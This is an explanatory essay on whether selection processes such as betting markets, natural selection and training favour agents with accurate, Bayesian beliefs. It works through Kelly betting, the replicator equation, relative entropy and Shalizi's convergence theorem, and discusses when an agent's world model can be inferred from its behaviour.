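# Does Selection for Resources Make Agents' Beliefs Bayesian, and Can Their World Models Be Read from Behaviour?

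## Selection, beliefs and world models: the terms of the question

In many processes, some members of a population gain at the expense of the rest, as when gamblers win one another's money or one genotype displaces another. In the simplest mathematical models of these processes, each member's share of the total changes by the same formula as Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities given evidence. Biologists, economists, philosophers and AI researchers have drawn different conclusions from that match. Some hold that selection tends to leave behind agents with accurate beliefs, while others hold that the population learns and its members may learn nothing. The dispute extends to artificial neural networks, because training also keeps what performs well and discards the rest, and because people want to infer a trained system's model of the world when they can observe only its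 behaviour.

### A betting pool

Ann and Ben each start with $50. Every week they bet all their money on Saturday's weather. Ann always puts 80% on rain and 20% on dry, and Ben always puts 40% on rain and 60% on dry. The pool takes no cut and divides all the money among the winning bets in proportion to their size. In the first week $60 is bet on rain and $40 on dry, so if it rains, Ann ends up with $66.67 and Ben with $33.33. An observer sees only the stakes. Will whoever holds the money after many Saturdays be a Bayesian? And what can the observer infer about Ann's and Ben's beliefs?

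Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, simulated a market of this kind with 100 bettors. Each began with an equal share of the money and a randomly chosen probability that an event would happen in each round. Each followed the rule that Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, worked out for gamblers who reinvest, which amounts to dividing all one's wealth among the outcomes in proportion to the probabilities one assigns them. After 15 rounds the event had happened 10 times, and the money was concentrated among bettors whose probability was close to two-thirds. The distribution of wealth matched almost exactly the curve that a statistician with no initial opinion would have calculated by Bayes' rule from 10 successes in 15 trials, although no bettor had changed their probability. The true chance was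 one half, so the richest bettors were wrong at that point, as anyone else relying on those 15 rounds would have been.

### The vocabulary

A *policy* is the rule that maps what an agent has observed, and any goal someone has set it, to its actions. Ann's policy is one line long. Okasha (2012), a philosopher of biology, gives a more complex example in *The Evolution of Bayesian Updating*. An animal is foraging, and there is no predator on half of all occasions, a snake on a third and a leopard on a sixth. The animal gets a warning signal whenever a predator is near, and only then, but the signal is the same for snakes and leopards. It can stay put, climb a tree or flee, and its policy specifies which it does when it gets the warning and which it does when it doesn't.

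*Bayes' rule* gives the probability of a hypothesis after some evidence by multiplying its earlier probability by the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, then dividing by the overall probability of the evidence. In Okasha's example, the probability of a snake is initially 1/3, a warning always comes when there is a snake, and warnings come half the time. The probability of a snake after a warning is therefore 1 × 1/3 ÷ 1/2, or 2/3, and the probability of a leopard is 1/3. Climbing is worth 4 offspring against a snake and none against a leopard, while fleeing is worth 1 against a snake and 2 against a leopard. After a warning, climbing therefore averages 8/3 offspring and fleeing averages 4/3. Over all occasions, animals that stay put when it is safe and climb when warned average 6.33 offspring, compared with 5.67 for those that flee when warned and 5 for those that ignore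 the warning.

In the *replicator equation*, the basic model of selection in evolutionary theory, each type's share of a population is multiplied by its fitness and divided by the average fitness. Ann's and Ben's shares of the money follow this equation. If "Ann's odds are right" and "Ben's odds are right" are rival hypotheses with even chances, then once it rains, Bayes' rule gives Ann's hypothesis a probability of 0.8 × 0.5 ÷ 0.6, or two-thirds, which is also her new share of the money. Wealth share corresponds to the prior probability, and the fraction staked on the actual outcome corresponds to the probability of the evidence under the hypothesis. *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference* (Iacovacci, 2026) sets out the same correspondence term by term for genotypes, and shows that it holds for pure selection in infinite populations but breaks down once there is mutation. Anything that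 grows in proportion to its size and is measured as a share of a total also has this mathematical form, whether or not any inference is going on.

*Relative entropy*, written D(p‖q), measures how far a set of probabilities q lies from the true ones p. It is the sum, over outcomes, of p ln(p/q), in units called nats. It is zero when the two sets agree and positive otherwise, but it is not an ordinary distance. Suppose the true chance of rain is 60%. Ann and Ben are then each 20 points out, but the relative entropy is about 0.105 for Ann and 0.081 for Ben, because Ann keeps so little money on dry weather that she loses heavily on a dry Saturday. By the growth law, differences in relative entropy are differences in long-run growth rates, so Ben ends up with nearly all the money. The pool of hypotheses is *misspecified*, meaning that none of them is true, so selection can only favour the better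 of the two.

All this assumes a *stationary* environment, one whose probabilities do not change over time. If the climate shifts, the current distribution of wealth reflects the old climate.

An *implicit belief* is a probability that an agent acts as if it held, whether or not anything inside the agent represents it. If Ann bets as Kelly prescribes, her implicit belief in rain is 80%. The physicist Seth Lloyd applies the idea to organisms that draw energy from their surroundings without estimating anything (*Thermodynamics + Natural Selection = Bayesian Inference*, 2025). In his model, an organism's implicit probabilities are the probabilities of environmental states that would make its way of extracting work the best possible one.

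That assumption matters. Kelly imagined a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week and forbids him to reinvest. This gambler should put the whole dollar on whichever outcome has the higher expected return. If $60 of every $100 bet is on rain, an observer who sees him bet on rain can infer only that he thinks rain is more than 60% likely. Many other bettors follow Kelly's rule but, out of caution, stake only half of what it recommends. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that such a bettor places the same bets as someone who follows the rule in full and whose belief is halfway between the cautious bettor's and the market's. At a market probability of 60%, a cautious bettor who believes rain is 80% likely and a bold one who believes it is 70% likely place the same bet. Their bets at other prices would differ if the bold bettor's belief stayed at 70%, but not if the bold bettor treated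 the price as evidence and always settled on a belief midway between 80% and the price. A quantity is *identifiable* if the available observations fix it uniquely, given stated assumptions. Here the belief is identifiable only if the observer already knows how the bettor turns beliefs into bets.

Ann's bets do not affect the weather, so she needs only a probability of rain. An agent whose actions change its environment needs a *world model*, a description of how the environment responds. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, define it as an approximation, with bounded error, to the probability of each next state given the present state and action. They distinguish this from another common meaning, a representation of the present state alone. A network that encodes where the pieces stand on a board has a world model in that weaker sense, even if it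 cannot predict what a move will do. Their result assumes a bound on *regret*, which is how far an agent's performance falls short of a stated best alternative. In their case, the alternative is an agent that achieves each goal as often as possible.

### Three meanings of "Bayesian"

Calling an agent Bayesian can mean that its probabilities are coherent, that it updates them by Bayes' rule, or that they are accurate. People conflate these meanings, but they differ in the betting pool.

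*Coherence* means that the agent's probabilities obey the probability calculus, so none is negative and those of exclusive and exhaustive possibilities add up to one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Bayesian Epistemology* illustrates the usual argument for coherence with someone who gives a proposition a probability of 0.75 and its negation 0.30. If this person pays $75 for a bet that returns $100 when the proposition is true, and $30 for the matching bet on its negation, they spend $105 and get back $100 whether or not the proposition is true.

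*Updating* is how an agent's probabilities change over time, and coherence does not require them to change by the Bayesian rule. As Okasha recounts, Bayesians in the 1960s took the rule for granted until Ian Hacking pointed out that an agent could have coherent probabilities at every instant and still change them in some other way.

*Accuracy* is agreement with the actual frequencies, and an agent can be coherent and update correctly without being accurate. According to the encyclopedia entry, subjective Bayesians permit any coherent starting beliefs, including ones on which seeing a hundred black ravens makes the next raven less likely to be black.

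In the simulated market, the bettors' stakes are coherent from the start, without any selection, because fractions of a person's whole wealth are always non-negative and add up to one. None of the bettors updates, but a few are accurate, and in the long run those few hold the money. So in this case, the claim that "selection makes agents Bayesian" is true if "Bayesian" means accurate, trivial if it means coherent, and false if it means that agents update.

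### Where the Bayesian part is

It is also ambiguous whether the word applies to the selection process, the policy that survives it, or the mechanism inside the agent that produces the policy.

In the market, the updating happens in the market process. Money moves by Bayes' rule, and so does the market price, which is the average of the bettors' probabilities weighted by wealth. Lloyd likewise credits the inference to the population as a whole. Evolutionary game theory has models in which the players update and models in which the process does, and *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (2026) distinguishes the two. In some models, the players infer an opponent's strategy in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma by Bayesian updating, and selection then acts on that habit as it would on any other trait. In others, the players infer nothing and the update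 happens through the replicator equation. Shalizi (2009) showed in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* that Bayesian updating follows the replicator equation, as a special case of selection without variation, but this does not imply that whatever obeys the replicator equation is reasoning.

An agent's policy can match what a Bayesian reasoner would do even if the mechanism behind it isn't Bayesian. Okasha's animal does best if it climbs when warned. An ideal reasoner would do the same after computing the two-thirds chance of a snake, but the animal can do it by reflex, without using probabilities. Okasha explicitly calls such an animal Bayesian only in an "as if" sense, and distinguishes it from an animal that may behave the same way but has internal belief-like states, which it revises as signals come in. In an artificial network, the policy is the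 mapping from inputs to outputs, and the mechanism is the computation the weights perform in between.

Classical theorems in control theory show that an agent that cannot see the full state of its environment can act optimally by keeping a belief state, a probability distribution over what it cannot see. Nayebi (2026) points out in *What Capable Agents Must Know* that these theorems leave open whether the agent needs a belief state to act optimally.

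### Wentworth's selection theorems

In *Selection Theorems*, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth (2021) gave this family of questions a shared name and proposed looking for results about which kinds of agent a selection process will favour across a broad class of environments. The process might be natural selection, economic competition or the training of a machine-learning system. Wentworth defines a kind of agent by its "type signature", a phrase from programming. It covers the agent's representation (its parts, such as a utility function and a probability distribution), its interfaces (what passes between those parts and the world) and its embedding (how this abstract description relates to the physical system that carries it out).

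Many of the selection theorems on Wentworth's list do not mention selection. They show only that any agent without a certain structure does worse than another agent could, and the reader has to add the assumption that agents that do worse tend to disappear. The list includes coherence theorems, which derive probabilities and utilities from the requirement that an agent avoid sure losses, and the good regulator theorem, which concerns whether a controller must model what it controls.

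It also includes the Kelly criterion, which needs much less added to it. Kelly proved that a gambler who bets the right fraction of his capital will, with probability one, eventually get ahead of a gambler who keeps to any other fraction, and stay ahead. The reason, he wrote, had "nothing to do with the value function" the gambler attaches to money. It was that logarithms of wealth add up over repeated bets. So the theorem gives nobody a reason to *want* logarithmic growth; it identifies who will have the money. (Kelly was careful about the scope of this. He had compared his gambler only with others who also bet in fixed proportions, and left open how it would fare against strategies that change with time or past results.)

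Wentworth identifies embedding as his approach's weak point. He writes that the utility function and probability distribution in the coherence theorems relate to the agent's low-level implementation "via behavioral equivalence", meaning that the agent acts like something that has them. Similarly, under the Kelly criterion, Ann's success would show that she bets like someone with good probabilities, but she would do just as well if she had copied the same percentages from an unrelated source. In the discussion under the post, Wentworth said he expected later theorems to deal with embedding, which would let researchers use evidence about internal structure as well as behaviour. He followed the post with a set of conjectures, *What Selection Theorems Do We Expect/Want?* (2021). A reader who returned to the programme a couple of years later had seen little research on it in the meantime. Nayebi's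 paper explicitly takes up the programme again, treating an agent's choice between two incompatible plans as a bet on which is likelier to succeed.

### Four positions

The most ambitious view is that selection favours accurate beliefs. In *Redefining Fitness*, Bettencourt, Grandison and Kemp (2025) treat a type's fitness as a probabilistic model of its environment and conclude that selection amplifies whichever type has the best model.

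On a more modest reading of the same equations, the population learns even if its members do not. For example, a market of a hundred bettors who never change their beliefs can, as a whole, update exactly as Bayes' rule requires.

Richens and colleagues argue that if an agent reliably achieves a wide enough range of multi-step goals, then regardless of any history of selection, its policy contains a world model that an observer who knows the goals can extract.

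An older objection from the theory of choice applies to all attempts to infer what an agent thinks from what it does. The objection is that behaviour does not determine beliefs, because an agent with different beliefs and suitably different aims would have done the same things.

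## The case that selection favours accurate beliefs

Economists call one form of this view the market selection hypothesis. According to *Long-run Heterogeneity in a Lucas' Tree Economy*, the hypothesis implies that traders disagree only in the short run, because whoever has the most accurate beliefs eventually gains all the wealth and sets the prices. Bettencourt and colleagues hold the corresponding view of evolution. Both versions are based on a calculation about a gambler.

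### Kelly's gambler

Kelly imagined a gambler with a private wire that brings him the results of baseball games while he can still bet on them. The teams are evenly matched, so he gets even money. If the results it brings are always correct, he should bet everything on each game and double his money each time.

Suppose instead that the wire is right 70% of the time. Betting everything still gives him the most money on average, since each bet multiplies his average wealth by 1.4. After 100 bets, that average is about 400 trillion times his starting money. But all of it comes from the one case in which the wire is right every time, which has a chance of about 3 in 10 quadrillion, and he is broke in every other case.

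Now let him bet a fixed fraction ℓ of his money each time. A win multiplies his money by 1 + ℓ and a loss multiplies it by 1 − ℓ. In the long run he wins 70% of his bets, so the logarithm of his money grows per bet by

0.7 ln(1 + ℓ) + 0.3 ln(1 − ℓ).

This is highest, at about 0.082, when ℓ = 0.4. In a typical run of 100 bets he multiplies his money by about 3,700.

Betting 40% and holding back 60% has the same effect as staking 70% on the team the wire names and 30% on the other team, because both leave him with 1.4 times his money if the wire is right and 0.6 times if it is wrong. So the best stakes equal the probabilities, and Kelly proved that this holds for any number of outcomes and any odds, as long as the bookmaker takes no cut. The gambler can ignore the odds because the logarithm of his return on an outcome is the logarithm of the odds plus the logarithm of his stake, and he can't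 change the odds. His stakes affect the expected logarithm of his return only through the sum of p ln q, where p is the true probability of each outcome and q is the fraction he stakes on it. That sum is lower than its value at q = p by the relative entropy D(p‖q), which is never negative.

The essay *Kelly isn't just about logarithmic utility* objects that most arguments that use repeated bets to justify Kelly betting assume the gambler cares about typical outcomes. Someone who cares about the average outcome could reasonably bet everything every time. This is a fair objection to Kelly betting as advice, but it does little to weaken the claim about selection, because gamblers who bet everything every time almost certainly end up with nothing.

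### The growth law

To carry this over to organisms, Bettencourt and colleagues write the fitness of type s in environmental state e as

wₛ(e) = α(e) p(e|s).

The factor α(e) is the return from the environment in state e, which is the same for all types, and p(e|s) is the probability that type s implicitly assigns to that state. For a gambler, α(e) is the number of dollars returned for each dollar bet on e when e occurs, and p(e|s) is the fraction of his money he bets on e.

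A type that lives through many rounds has its numbers multiplied by wₛ(e) in each one, so the logarithm of its numbers grows by ln α(e) + ln p(e|s). If state e turns up with a fixed probability p(e), the law of large numbers makes the average growth per round approach

gₛ = Σ p(e) ln α(e) + Σ p(e) ln p(e|s).

The second sum splits in two, because ln p(e|s) equals ln p(e) minus ln[p(e)/p(e|s)]. Averaging ln p(e) gives −H(E), where H(E) is the *entropy* of the environment, a measure of how unpredictable it is. Averaging the remaining part gives the relative entropy between the true probabilities and the type's own, written pₛ. So

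gₛ = mean ln α − H(E) − D(p‖pₛ).

Under this growth law, all types benefit equally from a rich environment and suffer equally from an unpredictable one. Types differ only in the last term, which is zero if a type's implicit probabilities are exactly right and negative otherwise.

Bettencourt and colleagues want to use this as a new definition of fitness. On the usual definition, a type is fit if it leaves many offspring, which makes it circular to say that fit types leave many offspring. It also makes a well-camouflaged butterfly unfit if a bird happens to eat it before it breeds. Defining fitness by a type's implicit model of the environment avoids both problems, but only if biologists can find p(e|s) without counting offspring. In their first example, Bettencourt and colleagues find it by dividing each type's payoffs, which are its reproductive success, by α.

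The law has a convenient form for gamblers. Odds imply probabilities, since a bookmaker who returns $2 for a winning $1 bet is in effect giving the outcome a one-half chance. *KellyBench* (2026), a benchmark for long-horizon decision making, gives a bettor's growth rate as the relative entropy of the market's probabilities from the truth minus that of the bettor's own. So a bettor who predicts most games correctly still makes money in the long run only if their probabilities are closer to the truth than the market's.

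Lloyd derives a physical counterpart, showing that in a population that updates by Bayes' rule, an organism's growth relative to the rest of the population equals its efficiency in converting free energy to work, divided by the temperature.

### Natural selection beside Bayes' rule

The growth law concerns the long run, but the match with Bayes' rule is exact in every round. Harper (2010), in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic*, matched the replicator equation to Bayes' rule term by term, and credited Shalizi with discovering the correspondence independently. The terms of the betting pool can be matched to both in the same way.

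| Bayes' rule | Replicator equation | Betting pool |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a hypothesis before the evidence | A type's share of the population before selection | A bettor's share of the money before the event |
| Probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true | The type's fitness in the state that occurred | Fraction of the bettor's money on the outcome that occurred |
| Overall probability of the evidence | Average fitness | Fraction of all the money on that outcome |
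| Probability of the hypothesis after the evidence | The type's share after selection | The bettor's share after the event |

In each column, the last entry is the first times the second, divided by the third. Fitness contains a factor α(e) that a probability does not, but the factor cancels because average fitness contains it too.

Bayesian updating is only a special case of the replicator equation because, as Harper explains, a type's fitness can depend on which other types are present, while the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis does not depend on how probable the other hypotheses are. Harper also proves a result for populations where fitness does depend on the other types. If some mixture of types is stable against small invasions, the relative entropy between that mixture and the current one keeps falling as selection moves a nearby population towards it.

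This theorem doesn't support the claim that selection favours accurate beliefs, because the target here is a state of the population. The process looks like learning, and Harper calls the shrinking quantity "potential information". But if two strategies each do better when rare, selection will bring them to some balance where neither has to be right about anything outside the population. Supporting the claim requires an environment that behaves the same way whatever the types do.

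### Three bettors who are all wrong

Suppose the true chance of rain is 70% and three bettors each bet all their money every week, split between rain and dry weather in fixed proportions. One puts 60% on rain, one 50% and one 90%. The table compares them with an accurate bettor, who puts 70% on rain, when the bookmaker offers even money on both outcomes and takes no cut.

| Fraction on rain | Relative entropy from the truth | Growth per round at even money | $1 after a typical 100 rounds |
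|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0 | 0.082 | about $3,700 |
| 60% | 0.022 | 0.061 | about $430 |
| 50% | 0.082 | 0 | $1 |
| 90% | 0.154 | −0.071 | less than a tenth of a cent |

The 90% bettor knows that rain is more likely than not and can bet on it at favourable odds, but still goes broke, while the 50% bettor, who doesn't know which outcome is more likely, breaks even.

The bookmaker's odds affect how much money everyone has, but not the ratios. Whenever it rains, the 60% bettor's money is multiplied by 0.6 times the odds and the 50% bettor's by 0.5 times the odds, so the ratio between them rises by a factor of 1.2. Whenever it is dry, the ratio changes by 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. With 70 wet weeks and 30 dry ones it comes to 1.2⁷⁰ × 0.8³⁰, or about 430 to 1. In general, the logarithm of the ratio between two types' shares grows on average by

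D(p‖p₂) − D(p‖p₁)

per round, where p₁ and p₂ are the two types' probabilities. The average fitness drops out, as it also does in continuous time. There, according to *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games*, the logarithm of a type's share grows at a rate equal to its fitness minus the average.

A statistician comparing two hypotheses does the same arithmetic. If she at first gives "the chance of rain is 60%" and "the chance of rain is 50%" equal probability, then after 70 wet weeks in 100 her odds are 430 to 1 in favour of the first. Both hypotheses are false, but she becomes nearly certain of the one closer to the truth in relative entropy, just as selection gives the closest type nearly all of the population.

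The typical result assumes 70 wet weeks in 100, but the number commonly varies by four or five either way. Each extra wet week in place of a dry one multiplies the 60% bettor's lead over the 50% bettor by 1.5, so with 65 wet weeks the lead is only about 57 to 1. After ten weeks, the 50% bettor has more money than the 60% bettor in about 15% of runs. After 100 weeks, this happens in about one run in a thousand.

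### Shalizi's theorem

So far each week's weather has been independent of the last. In real environments, conditions depend on earlier ones, and a creature's model of its environment may have the wrong structure as well as the wrong numbers. Robert Berk showed that when observations are independent and all the hypotheses are false, the posterior probability (the probability after the evidence) concentrates on the hypotheses nearest the truth in relative entropy. Shalizi's *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* extends this to data with complicated dependence. Shalizi found his results through the analogy with natural selection.

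The theorem replaces relative entropy with a *divergence rate* h(θ), the long-run relative entropy per observation between the true process and hypothesis θ. If h(Θ) is the lowest divergence rate that the available hypotheses can approach, the posterior density at θ grows exponentially at the rate h(Θ) − h(θ), which is zero for a hypothesis as good as the best and negative for all others. This is the same growth law as before, with growth measured relative to the best competitor.

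The most basic condition is that each hypothesis's average performance per observation approaches a fixed value as data accumulate. Performance here means the logarithm of the ratio of the data's probability under the hypothesis to their probability under the true process. Shalizi comments that it is hard to see how Bayesian updating could succeed if past performance were no guide to the future.

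The other substantial conditions limit how much weight the starting distribution can give to hypotheses that do well for a while and then fail. One example is the hypothesis that the last ten days of weather will repeat forever. It fits those ten days perfectly and will soon fail, but tomorrow the hypothesis that the last eleven days will repeat will fit just as well. If the starting distribution gives such hypotheses too much weight, most of the probability at any given time can belong to one that is about to fail. The equivalent in a population is many kinds of narrow specialist, some of which will always have been lucky so far. Shalizi calls one of the conditions that rule this out "frankly annoying" because it is awkward to check. Several of the conditions also depend on how the starting distribution fits the process that generates the data, so examining the starting distribution alone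 is not enough to verify them.

Shalizi's main example shows that a learner can predict accurately without a correct picture of the world. A simple machine with two internal states produces a string of 0s and 1s in which the 1s always come in blocks of even length. The learner's hypotheses are all the processes in which the probability of the next symbol depends only on a fixed number of earlier symbols and no sequence is impossible. None of these hypotheses is true, because whether the current block of 1s can end depends on whether its length so far is odd or even, and a block can be longer than any fixed number of symbols.

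Every hypothesis has a positive divergence rate, but hypotheses with longer memories can have rates arbitrarily close to zero. So the posterior keeps moving to hypotheses with longer memories without ever settling, and the learner's predictions converge on the correct ones. Yet the learner will always give the wrong answer when asked whether a single 1 can ever appear between two 0s.

Shalizi also notes that nearly all of these results would hold for a measure of loss other than the negative logarithm of probability, provided that total loss per unit of time converges. This generality weakens the case for accuracy, because a process of this kind favours the type with the lowest long-run loss, and that type has the best probabilities only if the loss measures the quality of probabilities.

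### A market that prices like one Bayesian

If the three bettors play against one another instead of a bookmaker, their stakes set the odds, and the price of rain is the wealth-weighted average of their probabilities. With equal wealth, that is (60 + 50 + 90)/3, or about 67%. A wet first week shifts wealth towards the 90% bettor and raises the price to 71%, while a dry first week lowers it to 58%.

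Suppose a single Bayesian thinks that each of the three might be right and gives each a probability equal to that bettor's share of the money. Her overall probability of rain is then the same weighted average as the market price. After seeing the week's weather, she revises her confidence in each bettor by Bayes' rule. The bettors' shares of the money change by the same rule, so her forecast equals the market price in every later week too. Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that the price is this weighted average and that the shares follow Bayes' rule, for bettors who neither try to influence the price nor learn from it.

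The match depends on how people bet. *Some Existing Selection Theorems* notes that a financial market does not in general behave like a single agent maximising expected utility, even when nobody can take sure profits from it, but that a market of Kelly bettors does. Beygelzimer and colleagues also simulated 100 bettors who each staked a fifth of what Kelly's rule recommends. After 150 rounds, wealth was much more evenly spread than the Bayesian calculation predicts. The price kept fluctuating, as if recent rounds counted more than older ones.

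They also prove a bound that requires no assumptions about how events come about. A forecaster's *log loss* in each round is minus the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. Summed over all rounds, the market's log loss can exceed any given bettor's by at most ln(1/w), where w is the share of the money that the bettor began with. For 100 bettors who start with equal money, the bound is 4.6 nats, however long the market runs.

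The proof is that a bettor's wealth is now w times e to the power of the market's loss minus the bettor's loss, and no bettor can hold more than the total wealth. The guarantee holds even if an adversary picks the outcomes. But it only compares the market with its own members, so if they all forecast badly, the market may too.

In the three-bettor market, selection makes the price less accurate. The price starts at 67%, closer to the true 70% than any bettor's estimate, because the bettors' errors partly cancel. As the money moves to the 60% bettor, the price moves to 60%, and its relative entropy from the true probability rises from 0.0025 to 0.022. Shalizi points out more generally that an average of wrong models does at least as well as its members do on average, and that the advantage comes from their making different mistakes. Selection for the best single model removes that variety.

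*Kelly Betting as Bayesian Model Evaluation* (Beuoy, 2026) extends the market to bettors who revise their forecasts before the result is known. It uses this market to compare forecasters, and treats each one's bankroll as the probability that their model is correct. In its example, two forecasters with $50 each bet on a basketball game and revise their forecasts after each quarter, with one always a step behind the other. By the final quarter they agree that the home team has an 80% chance, and the slower one has lost $9.45 whoever wins. The market rewards whoever reaches the eventual consensus first, even if that consensus is wrong. Over a single game, the bankroll therefore partly measures agreement with other forecasters, and it takes many games for the outcomes to correct that.

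Beuoy tested the method on simulated games in which the first side to 100 points wins. In one comparison, the correct model used a 50% chance of winning each point and the incorrect model used 53%. After a single game, the correct model had the larger bankroll only 55% of the time. He then tried 110 pairings of correct and incorrect models, carrying the bankrolls over from game to game. After 50 games, the bankrolls identified the correct model at least as well as the standard scoring methods did in all but two pairings.

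### What the argument assumes

The argument requires growth to be multiplicative. *Adversarial Thermodynamics* (2025) contrasts Kelly's gambler, whose winnings multiply, with an engine, whose output of work adds up. Winnings also add up for a gambler who gets a new dollar each week and isn't allowed to reinvest. If the chance of rain is 70% and bets pay even money, he gains an average of 40 cents a week by betting the whole dollar on rain, but only 16 cents by splitting it 70–30 between rain and no rain.

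Stakes also have to be divisible, which Kelly lists with reinvestment as an essential requirement. An individual animal often cannot divide its stake because it has only one body, but a lineage can if its members behave differently from one another. If every type must put everything on one outcome, every type has an infinite relative entropy from the truth, and each type is eliminated the first time a different outcome occurs.

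In the simplest version, an agent gains only from what it staked on the outcome that occurs. Under other payoffs, the way an agent divides its effort may not match its implicit beliefs. In an example from Bettencourt and colleagues, there are two tasks and two environmental states, and each task yields 2 in its own state and 1/2 in the other. Suppose the first state comes up 70% of the time. The lineage that grows fastest puts about 83% of its members on the first task, because members on the wrong task still produce something. An observer who knows the payoffs can work back to 70%, but one who assumes the division of effort equals the believed probability will get 83%. If the first state comes up more than 80% of the time, the best lineage puts everyone on the first task, so an observer can infer only that the probability is at least 80%.

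(Bettencourt and colleagues conclude from this example that the mix of tasks comes to mirror the environment's probabilities. Their derivation has all members in the matching task in each state, which requires members to switch as the state changes. If members cannot switch, the replicator equation gives the whole population to whichever task suits the commoner state.)

A cut for the house has a similar effect. If the bookmaker returns $1.80 for a winning dollar instead of $2, the gambler following Kelly's formula in the 70% case bets 32.5% of his money on rain, bets nothing on dry weather, and keeps the rest. His stakes now depend on the odds and no longer equal his probabilities.

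The factor α(e) must be the same for all types. If the two-task example also includes a hardy type that produces 3 in either state, that type's growth rate is ln 3, or about 1.1, while the best division between the tasks gives only about 0.3. The hardy type wins however poorly it anticipates the environment. This can't happen in a betting pool, where everyone gets the same odds, but organisms differ in strength, speed and resistance to disease. Traders who save different fractions of their income violate the condition in much the same way. Selection does favour accuracy among types that are otherwise alike, but that is a much weaker claim than that selection favours accuracy in general.

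Selection alone creates no new types, so an accurate type, or at least a nearly accurate one, has to be present from the start. Selection also takes time. If the 60% bettor begins with a millionth of what the 50% bettor has, catching up takes about 230 rounds in a typical run. In a small population, a rare type can die out by chance long before that, and Bettencourt and colleagues accept that this random drift limits how much information selection can accumulate. Mutation supplies new types, but it also changes the kind of inference that the process matches. According to *Connections between sequential Bayesian inference and evolutionary dynamics* (2024), alternating rounds of mutation and selection match the procedure of a statistician tracking a hidden quantity that may have changed since the last observation.

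Finally, the environment must be stationary. Suppose that after 100 typical rounds at 70%, the chance of rain drops to 50%. The 50% bettor is now exactly right, but has only about 1/430 of the 60% bettor's wealth and gains on them by only about 2% a round, so catching up takes roughly another 300 rounds.

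## The case that the population learns while its members need not

None of the winners so far has learned anything. A bettor who always puts 70% on rain would keep doing so through a year of drought. The match between the replicator equation and Bayes' rule describes how the population changes. It implies nothing about how individual members respond to evidence, so it does not show that selection produces Bayesian agents.

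### One learner or a crowd

Suppose a new bettor does learn. Each week she bets all her money, and the fraction she puts on rain is the number of wet weeks so far plus one, divided by the number of weeks so far plus two. Bayes' rule gives this fraction if she starts by considering every chance of rain equally likely. At even money, she turns $1 into about $430 in a typical 100 weeks, while the bettor who always stakes 70% on rain makes about $3,700. Her early mistakes are expensive, so selection favours a fixed type that happens to be right over one that has to learn the odds. She has about as much money as a bettor who always stakes 60% after 100 weeks, but is typically almost 90 million times richer after 1,000.

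A vast crowd of bettors could instead split her first dollar evenly, with one bettor for every possible stake from 0 to 100%. None of them ever changes their stake, but every week the crowd bets the same total on rain as she would have, and wins the same amount. An observer who sees only the totals can't tell whether they come from one person who learns or a crowd in which nobody does.

Campbell (2016), in *Universal Darwinism As a Process of Bayesian Inference*, argues that the population-level process is inference in the full sense. He counts any process that involves a Bayesian update as Bayesian inference, which makes natural selection a counterexample to the view that only minds infer. Even if one accepts this definition, it applies to the population and gives no reason to think that the members infer anything.

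Bacteria provide a real case, described in *Cell behavior in the face of uncertainty* (Lacoste, Rivoire and Tourigny, 2023). An antibiotic kills most of a genetically identical population but spares a few cells that were already dormant. Once the drug is gone, the survivors start growing again, and the new population has roughly the same small dormant fraction. In the paper's model, a dormant cell always leaves one descendant, while a growing cell leaves two without the drug and none with it. If the drug arrives in a fraction p of generations, the best dormant share is 2p, up to p = 1/2. A clone with 20% of its cells dormant therefore acts as if it gave the drug a 10% chance, although each cell is simply dormant or growing. Lacoste and colleagues think the main limitation of the comparison with betting is that a population of cells has no gambler.

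The clone is both a population of cells and a member of a population of competing clones. *Multilevel selection as Bayesian inference, major transitions in individuality as structure learning* (Czégel, Zachar and Szathmáry, 2019) extends the match with Bayes' rule to groups within groups, so whether a member learns depends on the level being considered. A member can learn by containing a population that evolves. In the simulations of *From Bayes to Darwin* (2025), selection favours collectives that more accurately infer the statistics of a complex environment, and Darwinian evolution emerges among the units inside each collective.

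The population's learning is also limited. Czégel, Zachar and Szathmáry point out that their mathematics takes the types and levels as given, and that a population with a fixed structure cannot make its model more complex to suit a more complex environment. They treat the appearance of a new level, such as cells combining into an organism, as a separate process that corresponds to comparing whole models.

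Another limit is that a finite population only approximates Bayes' rule. In a standard model of finite populations, each generation is a random draw from the last, weighted by fitness. *Bayes and Darwin* (Czégel, Giaffar and colleagues, 2022) matches this model to a statistical method called a particle filter, which keeps a limited number of guesses and repeatedly redraws them at random, favouring those that predicted well. A good guess with few copies can therefore disappear by chance.

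If fitness depends on the other members, the population may not learn about its environment at all. *Connections between sequential Bayesian inference and evolutionary dynamics* includes a model with an adjustable reward for conformity. At the extreme setting, the fittest types are those closest to the population's average, regardless of the data.

### When cues make updating pay

Selection favours members that respond to evidence if they receive useful evidence. In *The fitness value of information*, Bergstrom and Lachmann consider an annual organism that develops into one of two forms and survives only if its form suits that year's environment. Suppose 70% of years suit the first form. Without a cue, the lineage that grows fastest produces the first form 70% of the time. With a perfect cue, every member can develop the form that suits the year.

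Bergstrom and Lachmann define the fitness value of a cue as the largest reduction in fitness at which selection would still favour using it. Here it is 0.61 nats per generation, the entropy of the environment, however many offspring the survivors leave. A lineage could lose almost 46% of its offspring by using the cue and still grow as fast as a lineage without it.

If the cue is fallible, its value is the *mutual information* between cue and environment, meaning the average amount by which the cue reduces uncertainty about the environment. An agent gets this full value only by responding correctly. Kemp and Bettencourt (2022), in *The Bayesian Origins of Growth Rates in Stochastic Environments*, show that with fair odds, an agent's long-run growth rate is

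g = I(E;S) − Σ P(s) D(P(E|s)‖X(E|s)).

I(E;S) is the mutual information between the environment E and the signal S. After signal s, the true probabilities are P(E|s) and the agent's stakes are X(E|s). The sum is over signals, so the usual relative-entropy penalty applies separately to each one.

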